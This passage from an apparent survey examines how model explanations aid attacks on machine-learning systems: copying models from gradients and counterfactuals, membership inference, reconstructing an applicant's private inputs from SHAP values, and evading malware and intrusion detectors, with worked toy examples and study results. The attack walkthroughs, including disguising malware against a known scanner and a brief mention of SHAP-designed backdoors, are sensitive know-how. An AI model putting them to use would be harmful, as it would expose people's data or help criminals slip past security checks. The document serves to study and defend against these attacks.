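*MEGEX* (2021), by Miura and colleagues, develops this kind of attack, in which the attacker has no data. The attacker trains a second network, called a generator, to invent useful inputs for training the copy. To improve the generator, the attacker needs to know how the target's output changes as the input changes. Existing methods estimate this from large numbers of ordinary queries, but a gradient explanation provides it directly. With 20 million queries on CIFAR-10, the copy made using gradients reached 92.3% accuracy, compared with 80.6% for an existing method. *SoK*, whose figures differ slightly, reports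 that the attack with gradients needed 2.5 million queries to match that method's accuracy at 20 million.

### Counterfactuals and the boundary

An attacker can learn from a plain refusal that an application is on the wrong side of the boundary, but not how far away the boundary is. A counterfactual adds an application on the other side, which lies on the boundary or very close to it if it is the nearest one. When the lender writes "With an income of $3,000 you would have been approved", the attacker learns that z is zero for someone with that income and the refused applicant's other details. This gives the attacker an equation, while the refusal alone gives only an inequality. Four suitable letters would reveal the lender's whole boundary, even though it has five numbers, because their overall scale doesn't affect any decision.

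One letter would be enough to copy the model if the lender let all four features change and reported the nearest approved application by straight-line distance. The shortest path from a point to a flat boundary is perpendicular to the boundary, and in a linear model the weights give that perpendicular direction. Without counterfactuals, the attacker has to find each boundary point by repeatedly halving a range, which took ten applications in the earlier income-threshold example.

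Models with curved boundaries take more work to copy. In *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*, Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020) attacked them by requesting a decision and a counterfactual for each input and training a surrogate on both. Each counterfactual lies across the boundary from its input, so the surrogate is trained on many examples of both outcomes even if one is rare. One of their datasets was Adult, which contains census records for 48,842 people and is used to predict whether each earns more than $50,000 a year.

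*SoK* reports that on Adult, the surrogate reached a fidelity of about 93% after 1,000 queries. The attacker knew how common each value of each feature was, but not which values tended to occur together. Part of the gain from counterfactuals comes from getting at least two labelled examples per query. The extra labels cannot explain all of it, because in another comparison an attacker who used counterfactuals and knew nothing about the distribution of the data did better than an attacker without counterfactuals who knew the distribution and had eight times as many labels.

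The counterfactuals in these tests were not always close to the boundary. Aïvodji and colleagues generated them with DiCE, a tool that can suggest several different ways to change a decision. In one example, the model would predict an income above $50,000 for a 33-year-old woman with no capital gains if she had a doctorate, worked one hour less a week and had capital gains of $33,703. An attacker can learn little about where the boundary lies from such a large change. Returning several varied counterfactuals still made copying easier, because the attacker saw more of the space of possible inputs.

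Decision trees can be copied exactly. A tree sorts applications by a series of questions, such as whether income is above $3,000 and whether the applicant missed more than one payment. The questions divide the possible applications into boxes, and all applications in a box get the same decision. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2025) shows how an attacker can recover these boxes. The attacker picks an application inside a region and asks for its counterfactual, the nearest application in that region with a different outcome. The attacker uses the answer to split the region, then searches each part in the same way. If a part contains no counterfactual, every application in it must get the same decision, so the attacker can stop searching it. The attack also works on ensembles, which combine the votes of several trees.

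Attackers could already copy single trees exactly if the service returned scores. Tramèr and colleagues used each box's score to identify it and changed one feature at a time to see when the score changed. Copying a credit-risk tree with 26 boxes took 1,150 queries on the commercial service BigML, which let them leave some features blank, or 1,722 when they filled in every feature. The method could miss questions if two boxes had the same score. On a spam filter with 219 boxes but only 78 distinct scores, the copy matched the target on only 87.2% of test emails when they filled in every feature. Counterfactuals avoid this problem, and *SoK* reports that in many settings they reduced the number of queries by orders of magnitude.

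The guarantee depends on the service always finding the nearest counterfactual and letting the attacker choose which region to search. Magara, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *CUTPURSE* that services in use rarely allow this. A lender that sends each refused applicant one rough suggestion reveals much less about its model.

### What a saved query is worth

In 2016, Google charged customers at least $0.50 per 1,000 predictions from another customer's model, according to Tramèr and colleagues. The table shows what the gradient attacks described above would cost at that price if an explanation cost no more than a prediction.

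| Target and goal | Queries without explanations | Queries with gradients | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model, service returns scores | 41 | 1 | $0.02 |
| Linear model, service returns decisions only | 2,050 | 1 | $1.02 |
| MNIST network, 95% accuracy | 1,000 | 10 | $0.50 |
| Small CIFAR-10 network | 10,000 | 100 | $4.95 |
| CIFAR-10 network, attacker has no images | 20 million | 2.5 million | $8,750 |

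A thousandfold reduction in queries can therefore save less than about a dollar, while an eightfold reduction can save thousands. MEGEX's saving is the only one in the table large enough to affect most attackers' plans, but the attack is still expensive with explanations, at $1,250. Amazon took about a tenth of a second to answer each query, so sending 20 million queries one after another would take 23 days, and sending 2.5 million would take about three.

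The lender's applications are slower and cost more to fake. If it received 1,000 a day, 2.5 million would be almost seven years of business, and its staff would notice long before then. But saving far fewer queries could still matter a great deal. If the lender returned only decisions and each fake application cost $20, copying its model would take about 250 applications and cost $5,000, at the rough rate of fifty queries per unknown number in Tramèr and colleagues' tests. With a gradient and a score, one $20 application would be enough. Saving that many queries on Google's service would have been worth about 12 cents.

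Copying a model with fewer queries is also harder to notice. Some defences look for customers who send unusually many or unusually varied queries. *SoK* notes that copying with counterfactuals can take so few queries that it looks like normal use, and that an attacker can spread queries across several false identities. A service that counts queries may therefore have to lower its limit when it starts giving explanations, which would inconvenience honest customers.

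Query counts from different studies are not directly comparable. A service may run its model many times to produce one LIME explanation or counterfactual, but most researchers count this as a single query. Studies also differ in the data attackers have and the models they attack. Each ratio in the table is meaningful because it compares attacks on the same kind of target, but comparing rows does not show which kind of explanation is most dangerous.

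### Taking an attack on feature attributions apart

Feature attributions may suggest which features an attacker should change, though they give neither a boundary point nor a rate of change. *AUTOLYCUS* (2023), by the three researchers who later wrote the review, is based on this idea. The attacker starts with a few known inputs, requests a LIME or SHAP explanation of each, changes the features that mattered most, and sends the changed inputs to the model. The attacker repeats this with the new inputs until the query budget runs out, then trains a surrogate on all the answers. On six datasets, the surrogates closely resembled their targets even when the attacker could send few queries. Adding noise to the explanations or the training data did not stop the attack.

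Those results show that the whole attack works but not how much the explanations contributed. To find out, Magara and colleagues at the University of Tübingen examined the parts of the attack separately. They used six datasets and five types of model, from logistic regression to random forests, giving 30 combinations. The attacker could send 100 queries on a small breast-cancer dataset and 1,000 on the others. In the main comparisons, the researchers divided the data and retrained the target model ten times for each combination, and compared the attacks from identical starting points.

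They first tested the ranking of features by having the attacker change three features at random instead of the three that the explanation ranked highest. If the ranking helped, random choice should have made the copies worse. For SHAP, the ranking changed average fidelity by −0.16 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.77 to +1.35. For LIME, the average change was −0.64 points, and the interval also included zero. Individual results varied widely around these averages. On a dataset of mushrooms, SHAP rankings raised fidelity by 9.8 points when the target was a decision tree and lowered it by 11.2 points when the target was a logistic model. The researchers found no rule that an attacker could use to predict when the ranking would help.

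LIME also reveals the ranges, called bins, into which it sorts each continuous feature. An explanation might list "income between $2,700 and $3,300" as counting against the applicant, and the attacker can use the edges of that bin as new values to try. Magara and colleagues compared this with moving one unit from the current value. If the unit were a dollar, the lender's attacker would go from $2,800 to $2,801 and learn almost nothing. Using the bin edge, the attacker would try $3,301, which is on the other side of the boundary. Bin edges raised fidelity by 6.7 points on average and by 41 points in the best case, a logistic model that matches crops to growing conditions.

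Only the service can reveal its model, but an attacker can calculate LIME's bin edges from data similar to the service's. By default, the edges are the quartiles of a set of background data, the values that divide it into four equal groups. In the 12 combinations where bin edges had clearly helped, the service's edges did 0.71 points worse on average than edges calculated from the attacker's own data, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. The attacker did not need much data. For the logistic crop model, edges calculated from one example of each of the 17 crops gave a gain of 40.7 points, compared with 40.9 from the service's edges.

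The explanation did help an attacker with poor data. When the attacker had examples of only six of the 17 crops, or four of the ten digits in a handwriting dataset, using the service's bin edges worked better than using the attacker's own in all eight combinations tested, by 5.4 points on average. Everything else was the same, so this difference directly measures what the explanation added. Removing the examples of most classes from the attacker's starting set had a much larger effect, lowering fidelity by about 20 points on its own.

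Finally, Magara and colleagues built an attack that never requests an explanation. The attacker calculates bin edges from their own data, spreads some early queries widely across the possible inputs, and then searches for the boundary between pairs of inputs that got different answers. The search halves the distance between each pair eight times, so it takes eight queries to find roughly the kind of point a counterfactual would supply.

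| Version of the attack | What it takes from the service's explanations | Average fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Random features, fixed steps | Nothing | 68.8% |
| Ranked features, fixed steps | Ranking | 69.6% |
| Original attack with LIME | Ranking and bin edges | 76.3% |
| Random features, attacker's own bin edges | Nothing | 76.8% |
| New explanation-free attack | Nothing | 80.1% |

On the four datasets with continuous features, the new attack beat the original by 6.9 points (95% interval 4.0 to 9.9). On the two datasets with only categorical features, such as the colour of a mushroom, it did 2.5 points worse. Categories have no natural order, so bin edges and midpoints mean little for them. The new attack also sometimes did worse than the original with only 100 queries, of which it uses up to 55 on the wide spread and the boundary search.

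Magara and colleagues attribute the 6.9-point gain to a stronger attack. The new attack left out the explanations but also used better-chosen queries, so the gain doesn't show that explanations hinder attackers. The fairer comparison is between the third and fourth rows of the table, which share a search method and differ only in the source of guidance. Their results differ by half a point, well within the margin of error. A lender that withheld LIME's bin edges would therefore stop the original attack from using them, but would gain little against an attacker with a few realistic applications to start from.

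### Why a number can reveal more than a ranking

These results differ from those for gradients partly because the numbers mean different things, even though a feature attribution also has one number for each feature. A gradient or a counterfactual gives the attacker information about the target that would otherwise take several queries to work out. A LIME bin edge describes the data instead, and a ranking gives only the order of the features.

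The difference also comes from how the attacker uses the numbers. The original attack used SHAP's attributions only to decide which features to change, so it ignored most of the information in them. Suppose the lender sends exact SHAP values for z, as in the example at the start. The applicant with an income of $2,800 gets −1.0 for income, and another with an income of $3,800 would get +1.0. Dividing the difference of 2.0 by $1,000 gives a weight of 0.002 for income. If the two applications differ in every feature, the attacker can calculate all four weights from two letters, without knowing the averages the lender used. The attacker couldn't calculate any of the weights from two letters that ranked the reasons but gave no numbers.

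This calculation works because the lender's model is linear and its SHAP values are exact. In a more complicated model, an attribution can depend on several features at once, and services often return approximate values. Magara and colleagues did not test this use of attributions, and they say their experiment does not rule out other uses.

Some evidence suggests that such uses can work on images. *SoK* describes an attack called DTMEA, in which the surrogate learns to reproduce the target's explanations as well as its predictions. The review singles it out because the researchers ran the same design with and without explanations. The explanations added up to 1.25 points of accuracy on MNIST and up to 9.25 on CIFAR-10, a harder task where predictions alone left the surrogate with more to learn.

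Magara and colleagues limit their conclusions to tables of data and to LIME and SHAP with default settings, although a second way of drawing LIME's bins gave similar results. Their attacker received a probability for every possible answer, knew what type of model to train, and started with examples from the same source as the target's data. An attacker without these advantages would make a worse copy and might gain more from an explanation, as the tests with missing crops and digits suggest.

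Leaving the numbers out of its refusal letters would help the lender protect its model from copying only if it also stopped returning exact scores, because five exact scores are enough to work out the whole model.

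## Experiments on recovering personal data from explanations

Someone who has copied the lender's model knows how it scores applicants but not whose records were used to train it. In membership inference, an attacker who has a person's details, such as her income and debts, tries to find out whether those records included hers.

These attacks work because models often overfit, which means they do better on the records they trained on than on new ones. A neural network with a million parameters can memorise much about individual records, but the invented lender's model has only five numbers, so it can't memorise much about any one of thousands of borrowers.

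### Three signs that a model trained on a record

One sign is how large and uneven the numbers in an explanation are. Training tends to push the decision boundary away from the training records, so a small change to one of those records hardly changes the output, and the gradients for that record are close to zero. In the lender's model, the factor s(1 − s) in the score's gradients is 0.24 for the refused applicant but about 0.02 for someone who scored 0.98, so the second person's gradients are about a twelfth as large.

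Another sign that a person's record was in the training data is the distance to a counterfactual, meaning how much her details would have to change to reverse the decision. If the model's decision boundary lies further from its training records, a past borrower whose record is among them should need a bigger change. An attacker can judge what counts as far by training shadow models, which imitate the target but were trained without the person's record. If the shadow models would approve her with about $200 more income and the lender asks for $400, she is a little more likely to be in the lender's training data.

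The third sign is how quickly the model loses confidence when the attacker changes the features that the explanation ranks highest. Measuring this takes extra queries. In *Please Tell Me More*, Liu, Wu and colleagues expected confidence to fall further for training records than for other records. That need not contradict the first sign, since the first sign concerns very small changes and a model that starts out nearly certain has more confidence to lose.

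### Counting the people an attack exposes

Suppose an attack scores people by how likely they are to be in the training data. Three past borrowers get 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three strangers get 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. There are nine ways to pair a borrower with a stranger, and the borrower has the higher score in six of them. That share, 0.67, is the attack's AUC (area under the curve). Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1.

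The AUC averages over everyone, so it is only about 0.505 for the attack mentioned earlier that exposes 1% of people and guesses about the rest. Researchers therefore also fix the false positive rate, the share of non-members the attack wrongly names, and report the true positive rate, the share of members it finds. With 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, a false positive rate of 1% means ten wrong names. At that rate, guessing would find ten members, while an attack with a true positive rate of 5.13% would find 51, so 51 of the 61 people it named would be members.

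The same attack is much less useful when members are rare. Among 100 members and 9,900 strangers, it would find five members and wrongly name 99 strangers. Experiments usually use equal numbers of members and strangers, which makes the attack look more alarming than it would be against a town's whole population. Some studies use a stricter false positive rate of 0.1%, which would reduce the number of wrongly named strangers to about ten.

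### Testing the variance of an explanation

Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2021), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, tested the first sign. For each explanation, they added up the squared differences between its numbers and their average. They called this total the variance and classed a record as a member if it fell below a threshold. In one version, they gave the attacker the best possible threshold to estimate the worst case. In another, the attacker had to estimate the threshold from shadow models, and did almost as well with only three.

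The researchers used six datasets. They drew four separate samples from each, trained one model on half of each sample and attacked all four models. They repeated this 25 times, which made 100 attacks per dataset. Half the records in each attack came from the model's training data, so guessing whether a record did would be right 50% of the time.

Attacks on gradients beat guessing on two datasets, shopping records with 600 features and Texas hospital stays with 6,170. Both models had overfitted. The Texas model predicted 98% of its training records correctly but only 52% of new ones. On the Adult census data and on records of diabetic patients, the models did about equally well on training records and new ones, and no attack beat guessing. The gradient attacks also failed on photographs, even where the model had overfitted badly, because the variance differs so much from one image to the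 next.

To isolate what explanations add, Shokri and colleagues also trained attack networks on explanations, predicted probabilities and the model's loss (a measure of its error on a record), separately and together. Combining the sources worked no better than using the strongest one alone, and the researchers found no evidence that an explanation helps an attacker who already has the loss. The lender's formula illustrates a possible reason. The gradients of its score differ between applicants only through s, so an attacker who has an applicant's score learns nothing more about her from the gradients' variance.

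If the lender sent only a decision and the gradients, the attacker would have no score to use and could get most of the information for the attack from the explanation.

Shokri and colleagues found that attacks on LIME and SmoothGrad explanations did no better than guessing. They suggested that these methods leak less because they query the model on unrealistic inputs, which may also make the explanations less accurate. Their evidence on LIME is thin. Because LIME is slow to compute, they tested it only on the two vulnerable datasets, using models trained on only 1,000 records. With models this small, the gradient attack also failed on the shopping data, but on the Texas data it worked and even did better than an attack on the model's predictions, a result they could not explain.

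### Measuring the distance to a counterfactual

Pawelczyk, Lakkaraju and Neel (2022), in *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Recourse*, tested the second sign with an attacker who gets one counterfactual per person. They trained neural networks on 5,000 records from each of three datasets: Adult, HELOC (home equity credit lines) and a set of diabetic patients. The attacker had another 5,000 records for training shadow models.

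They generated counterfactuals in three ways. SCFE follows the model's gradients towards the boundary, GS searches at random around the applicant, and CCHVAE uses a generative model to suggest a realistic applicant. With shadow models, the attacks on HELOC produced these results:

| Source of the counterfactual | AUC | Members found at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| SCFE | 0.583 | 1.35% |
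| GS | 0.503 | 3.72% |
| CCHVAE | 0.679 | 5.13% |

The attack on GS had an AUC little better than guessing, but at a low false positive rate it found almost three times as many members as the attack on SCFE. On the other two datasets, the same attack had an AUC between 0.499 and 0.510 and found between 0.95% and 1.59% of members, compared with 1% for guessing.

The best result, for CCHVAE, came from reading the distance the other way round, because members were closer to their counterfactuals than non-members were. Generative models tend to produce examples that resemble their training data, and Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest that this tendency outweighed the effect of the boundary. A real attacker would have to work out in advance which way to read the distance.

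Pawelczyk and colleagues tested attacks that used counterfactuals and attacks that used the model's loss, but none that used both, so their results don't measure how much a counterfactual helps an attacker who already has the loss. On some artificial datasets with many features, the distance between a record and its counterfactual revealed more than the loss did, even though the attacks that used the loss also used the correct answer for each record. The attacks were weaker on the real datasets, and Pawelczyk and colleagues think one reason may be that these datasets had fewer than 50 features.

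In *Quantifying the Privacy of Counterfactuals by Leveraging Membership Inference Attacks*, Babaei, Wang and colleagues (2026) later repeated the distance attack with four ways of generating counterfactuals and found even less leakage. The AUC was between 0.47 and 0.51 on HELOC, Adult and a newer census income dataset. It was higher only on Compas, a set of 6,172 records for predicting whether people will reoffend, where it reached 0.65. They did not test CCHVAE, so their results do not contradict the 0.679.

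They also built an attack that never queries the model, so limits on queries cannot stop it. The attacker collects counterfactuals that the lender has sent to other people and checks whether the target person's record lies unusually close to them, compared with 500 reference records from the same population. The full attack combines six tests of roughly this kind, which researchers had designed for synthetic data.

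This attack was still close to guessing on the two large census datasets, with AUCs between 0.505 and 0.514. It did best on Compas with SCFE counterfactuals, where its AUC was 0.694 and it found 2.9% of members at a 1% false positive rate. Babaei and colleagues conclude that realistic counterfactuals are the most vulnerable, but their highest score doesn't fit that conclusion well, because SCFE doesn't build its counterfactuals from real records.

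### Attacks on image classifiers

Liu and colleagues first repeated the older kind of attack on four image datasets and got about the same results with the model's outputs alone as with explanations added. They then built an attack based on the third sign. It blurs the highest-ranked pixels in an explanation, a few more at each step, and records the model's confidence. It does the same with the lowest-ranked pixels, then trains a network to recognise the pattern that training images produce.

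In *DeepLeak*, Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues (2026) instead gave their attack network only the explanations. The table shows results on the CIFAR-10 photographs at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Each range covers seven explanation methods, including SHAP, LIME and SmoothGrad.

| Attack | What it uses | Members found |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | Nothing | 0.1% |
| Older attack | Outputs | 0.2% |
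| Older attack with explanations | Outputs and explanations | 0.1% to 0.3% |
| Liu and colleagues | Outputs, confidence on blurred images, explanations | 3.8% to 4.1% |
| Ben Hmida and colleagues, standard design | Explanations | 0.07% to 0.52% |
| Ben Hmida and colleagues, strengthened design | Explanations | 0.95% to 10.38% |

Only the comparison between the two versions of the older attack comes close to isolating the effect of the explanations, and it shows almost no gain. Liu and colleagues' newer attack is far stronger, but it also uses the model's outputs in new ways. It found nearly the same share of members with all seven explanation methods, even though the methods work very differently. That suggests much of its strength comes from what all seven versions of the attack have in common, such as repeated queries with altered images.

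Ben Hmida and colleagues' results for their strengthened attack call for caution for a different reason. In the standard design, the attacker trains a shadow model and compares its explanations for members and non-members from the same source. This design gave results near chance, so the researchers took the non-members from a different source. If the non-members in the final test also differ in kind from the training images, an attack could do well by telling the two kinds apart without recognising which images the model had trained on. The researchers also ran each attack with 20 random seeds and kept the best result.

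In Ben Hmida and colleagues' main experiments, the attacker also held part of the target's training data. When they gave the attacker separate data instead, the share of members found fell from 10.4% to 5.7% for SmoothGrad and from 10.3% to 4.6% for LIME, but rose from 6.8% to 9.0% for VarGrad, a related method. These figures are still well above chance, so Shokri and colleagues' null results for LIME and SmoothGrad may reflect a weak attack. Ben Hmida and colleagues did not test the same attacker on the model's ordinary outputs, so their scores do not show how much explanations help an attacker who already has those outputs.

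### Explanations that contain real records

Some explanations include training records, so they expose people without an attacker having to run any statistical test. One version of DiCE, the counterfactual tool from the copying experiments, searches the training data for a similar person with a different outcome and returns that person's record. Another method, NICE, finds a similar real person and copies that person's values into the application one at a time until the decision changes.

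Babaei and colleagues counted how many training records each counterfactual matched exactly. For NICE, the average was 0.76 on Adult and about three on Compas. Several people can share the same values when a dataset has only eight or nine features, so a match does not always identify one person. But a lender using a method like NICE might unknowingly send one customer another customer's details. SCFE and the gradient-based version of DiCE produced almost no exact matches.

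Müssener, Suntaxi and colleagues (2026), in *On the antagonism of explainability and privacy*, attacked seven kinds of explanation, including SHAP and DiCE. They report that all seven allowed membership inference and that four also let an attacker extract training data. They picked methods whose output contains at least one unaltered value from the training data, and they set DiCE to return real records, so the results don't mean that explanations in general leak. One of the seven is a chart of how predictions change with a single feature, such as age, where each line represents one person from the training data.

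Shokri and colleagues studied explanations that list the training records with the most influence on a decision. A record often heavily influences its own prediction, so an attacker can submit someone's details and check whether the explanation lists the same record. If it does, the attacker knows for certain that the person's record was in the training data. When the explanation listed five records, this test exposed 21% of the training records in Adult and 63% of those in the hospital data.

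People unlike most others in the data were often easier to expose. When the explanation listed only one record, the test exposed 61% of the hospital patients under ten years old, compared with 33% of all patients. In the Adult dataset, it exposed 21% of people recorded as Asian or Pacific Islander, compared with 10% overall. Black people, however, were exposed slightly less often than average.

An attacker can also recover records without knowing anyone's details beforehand. After each query, Shokri and colleagues' attack chooses the next one so that the records it has already found would have no influence and the explanation has to show a new record. It recovered 1,790 of 1,800 records from a set of dog and fish images with 2,048 features each, but only about 4% to 5% of the records in Adult and the hospital data. The training sets held no more than 2,000 records, far fewer than a real lender's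 would. Lenders also have little reason to give customers this kind of explanation, so the danger comes mainly from insiders who have access to it.

### Blurring explanations

Ben Hmida and colleagues tried to reduce leakage by altering explanations after computing them. They capped extreme values, set small ones to zero and added random noise. The refused applicant's attributions were −1.0 for income, −0.6 for missed payments, −0.4 for debt and −0.3 for years in the job. With a cap of 0.8 and a cut-off of 0.35, they become −0.8, −0.6, −0.4 and 0, and a little noise might turn them into −0.77, −0.66, −0.38 and 0.05. She can still see that income counted most. For methods with adjustable settings, such as SHAP and LIME, the researchers also searched for settings that leaked less.

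Across 15 explanation methods, the defence reportedly cut leakage by 46.5% to 95% and reduced usefulness by at most 3.3% on average. Some methods still leaked a lot. Anchors, which explains a decision with a short if-then rule, still exposed 14.2% of training-set members on CIFAR-10, down from 45.4%.

The usefulness figure means less than it seems to because Ben Hmida and colleagues counted an explanation as useful if it changed little when the input changed slightly. By that measure, a lender that sent every applicant the same explanation would score perfectly. They also chose the settings by testing them against their own attack, and they acknowledge that the result has no formal guarantee, so a different attack might do better.

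Differential privacy does offer a guarantee. It adds randomness so that including or leaving out any one person's record changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, where a smaller ε means stronger protection. Pawelczyk and colleagues show what this means if the whole process that produces counterfactuals meets the condition. They use balanced accuracy, the average of the share of members that an attacker identifies and the share of non-members that the attacker correctly clears. For any attacker,

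balanced accuracy ≤ 1/2 + (1 − e^(−ε))/2

With ε = 0.1, no attacker can be right more than 54.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With ε = 1 the limit is 81.6%, and with ε = 8 it is 99.98%, which is almost no restriction.

Ben Hmida and colleagues compared their method, which alters the explanations, with DP-SGD, a form of differentially private training, at values of ε between 8 and 10. DP-SGD often reduced measured leakage sharply, although its formal guarantee at those values is weak. On CIFAR-10, the share of members exposed by SmoothGrad fell from 10.4% to 0.2% with private training and to 0.8% with altered explanations. For Anchors, private training helped much less, leaving 41.8% exposed. Private training also made the models 2.5% to 10% less useful, whereas altering the explanations does not change the model. Pawelczyk and colleagues warn that private training could also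 move the decision boundary, so that refused applicants would have to change more to get approved.

### Reading an applicant's details from her letter

Differential privacy in training protects past borrowers, but it doesn't protect a new applicant if an attacker gets her refusal letter. Ben Hmida and colleagues report that Luo and colleagues built two attacks that reconstruct a person's private inputs from the Shapley values (the shares that SHAP calculates) in her explanation, and showed that both worked on leading commercial machine-learning services.

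The lender's model shows how this can work. As in the copying example, an attacker can calculate the weights from two letters about invented applicants who differ in every feature. From the same letters, the attacker can work out that the average income, where the attribution would be zero, is $3,300. The attacker then gets hold of the refused applicant's letter, which lists −1.0 for income. Dividing that by the weight of 0.002 puts her income $500 below the average, at $2,800. The same method gives her debts, years in the job and missed payments. With a more complicated model, the attacker would need more examples and might get only an estimate.

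Even if the lender rounded its attributions to the nearest 0.5, the attacker would still know that her income was between $2,675 and $2,925. The attribution for missed payments would become −0.5, which is consistent with between about 0.56 and 1.19 missed payments, so she must have missed exactly one. A letter that ranked the reasons without giving numbers would reveal far less, and she would still learn what to improve.

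The attacker usually has to steal or intercept the letter first, perhaps with a stolen email password, so this attack combines the two kinds of risk. Protecting her mailbox better or leaving numbers out of the letter would stop it. If the mailbox also holds a copy of her application form, the thief can read her income there and doesn't need the explanation.

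## Tests of fooling a decision with and without knowledge of the model

In evasion, the attacker tries to cause a wrong decision, such as approval for a forged application or a clean result for a malicious file. This differs from working out an applicant's income from her letter, which doesn't change the lender's decisions. Someone copying a model can send it meaningless inputs, but in evasion a forged payslip has to look real and a disguised malicious program still has to run.

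Some attackers know the model's parameters. Others can only send inputs and see the answers. Those who can't do even that have to prepare the attack on a surrogate model. How much an explanation helps an attacker depends on which of these kinds of access they have.

### What knowing the weights saves

Take an invented malware scanner that counts three things in a program: encrypted sections, risky commands, and missing labels (details such as the publisher's name that honest programs usually include). It computes

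score = 4 × encrypted sections + 1 × risky commands + 2 × missing labels − 20

and blocks any program that scores zero or more. A criminal's program has three encrypted sections, five risky commands and five missing labels, so it scores 7. Rewriting an encrypted section would take her three hours, replacing a command two hours, and filling in a label half an hour.

If the attacker knows the weights, she can calculate that filling in labels takes the least work of any way to lower the program's score by more than 7 points. She fills in four labels in two hours, and the program passes on the first attempt with a score of −1.

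If the attacker can only submit programs and see whether they pass, her work and number of failures depend on what she changes first. If she starts with the labels, she fails three times before passing. If she starts with the commands, she replaces all five, still fails, and then has to fill in two labels as well, for a total of 11 hours of work and six failures. If the scanner also returned its score, she could fill in one label, see that each is worth 2 points, and fail only once.

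With only a surrogate, she can't check whether her changes will fool the real scanner. Suppose she trains her own scanner on public samples, and it learns a weight of 3 for missing labels and a constant of −24, with the other weights correct. Her program scores 8 on the surrogate, and filling in three labels lowers the score to −1. The real scanner gives the changed program a score of 1 and blocks it. If she fills in a fourth label to be safe, it passes.

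Suppose the scanner explains its decisions with counterfactuals, such as "This program would have passed with one missing label instead of five." That explanation saves an attacker who sees only the decisions at least three failed attempts, but it saves none for an attacker who knows the weights. Those failures might ruin the first attacker's plan if the vendor sees every attempt, but they hardly matter if she tests on her own computer.

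A ranking of features would help her less. Encrypted sections add 12 points to her program's score, missing labels 10 and commands 5, so an accurate ranking would put encrypted sections first. Rewriting two of those sections would work, but would take six hours instead of two. The ranking is based only on how much each feature adds to the score. She also needs to know which features are quick to change, and she knows that better than the vendor does.

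### How much a surrogate is worth

MITRE D3FEND's *Create Proxy AI Model*, an entry in a catalogue of security techniques, lists three ways to get a surrogate. An attacker can train one on representative data, imitate the target by querying it, or use a model that someone else has trained. An attacker who can't query the target is limited to the first or third method and has to guess how the target was built.

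Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023), in *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, measured how wrong guesses about a model affect attacks on it. They had been trying to test the commercial models of large technology companies but didn't know what data to train a surrogate on, how to balance the categories, or which type of model to use. They therefore set up three simple image tasks, such as telling cats from dogs, and collected one set of 10,000 images for each task from Bing and another from Google. They combined these with four levels of balance between the categories and three types of model, and ran about 13,000 tests.

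Alecci and colleagues found that attacks were noticeably weaker when the surrogate and target differed in data source, balance or type of model. This suggests that even a general description of a model could help an attacker who has only a surrogate, just as knowing whether the target was hardened helped in Fenaux and colleagues' tests. However, Alecci and colleagues also found that simple alterations to an image, which need no surrogate, fooled the models effectively.

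Full knowledge doesn't guarantee success either. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, 2020) describes attacks by a team that included Microsoft researchers on their organisation's own systems, which had millions of users. The attackers knew every software component and all the models' parameters, yet seldom succeeded at the first attempt. The weaknesses they found were often in the ordinary code that combined the outputs of several models, which an explanation of any single model would not reveal. The paper suggests that systems should stop answering after several suspicious inputs, because even well-informed attackers need several attempts.

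### Attacks guided by explanations

Several researchers have used explanations to disguise malware. According to *Explainable AI-based Intrusion Detection System for Industry 5.0* (2024), a review of the field, Kuppa and colleagues used three methods of generating counterfactuals to attack classifiers whose parameters they didn't know. They succeeded at evasion, membership inference, poisoning and model extraction. For evasion, they changed details that don't affect how the malicious files run. *SoK: Explainable Machine Learning for Computer Security Applications* adds that they used the counterfactuals to find the features that most influenced the classifier's decision.

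These successes show that counterfactuals can guide an evasion attack, but not how much they help. To measure that, researchers would have to alter the same harmless details without using the counterfactuals and compare the results. That could change the conclusion, as Magara and colleagues' comparison did for copying.

The Industry 5.0 review also describes an attack that used SHAP to evade a detector of botnets (networks of hijacked computers). An attacker who can query the detector for scores may not need the owner's help to run SHAP.

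An attacker doesn't always need to query the target. *A Survey on Adversarial Attacks for Malware Analysis* (2021) describes an attack that uses explanations of the attacker's own substitute model. The attacker finds the features that matter most to the substitute and changes them one by one in the malicious file. This works if the real classifier relies on similar features, and the survey reports that it was very effective against classifiers whose internals the attacker couldn't see. If the vendor also released explanations, the attacker could check whether the two models rely on the same features. This would help most when the attacker's substitute was poor, just as LIME's bins were most useful for copying when the attacker had poor data.

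Explanations can also help an attacker who tampers with a model during training. *SoK: Explainable Machine Learning for Computer Security Applications* cites work by Severi and colleagues, who used SHAP to design backdoors for malware detectors. A backdoor is a pattern that the attacker plants in the training data so that the trained model treats any file containing it as safe. This attack requires influence over the training data, which most people who receive an explanation don't have.

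Developers can use the same information to find weak models before attackers do. *Explaining Black-box Android Malware Detection* (Melis, Maiorca and colleagues, 2018) used gradients to find the features that most influenced detectors of malicious Android apps. Earlier work had shown that a few changes to an app could be enough to evade such detectors, and the explanations helped show which models were vulnerable to such changes. The vendor of the invented scanner could learn in the same way that the scanner relies too heavily on labels that anyone can fill in, without having to show the explanations to anyone else.

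### Detectors that give outsiders no answer

Most of these attacks assume that the attacker can at least see the detector's decisions. According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2026), this is usually wrong for network intrusion detection systems, which watch an organisation's traffic and alert its staff to break-ins. Because the alerts go to the staff, an outsider sees no gradient, score or decision. An attacker can alter traffic at random, which gives inconsistent results, or train a substitute model on similar traffic and hope that an attack that fools it also works on the real detector.

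The argument applies to explanations too. If the detector explains an alert to an analyst inside the organisation, the attacker sees neither the alert nor the explanation, just as the trespasser never saw Swire's hidden camera. The explanation could help an attacker only if it leaked or if the attacker had already gained access to the analysts' computers.

Real traffic also limits what an attacker can change. In an experiment, a researcher can edit the list of numbers that the model receives, but a real attacker has to send packets of data that produce those numbers. Enlarging one packet to raise the maximum packet length, for example, also raises the average length, so the attacker can't set each number separately. The altered traffic must still do the harm the attacker intended.

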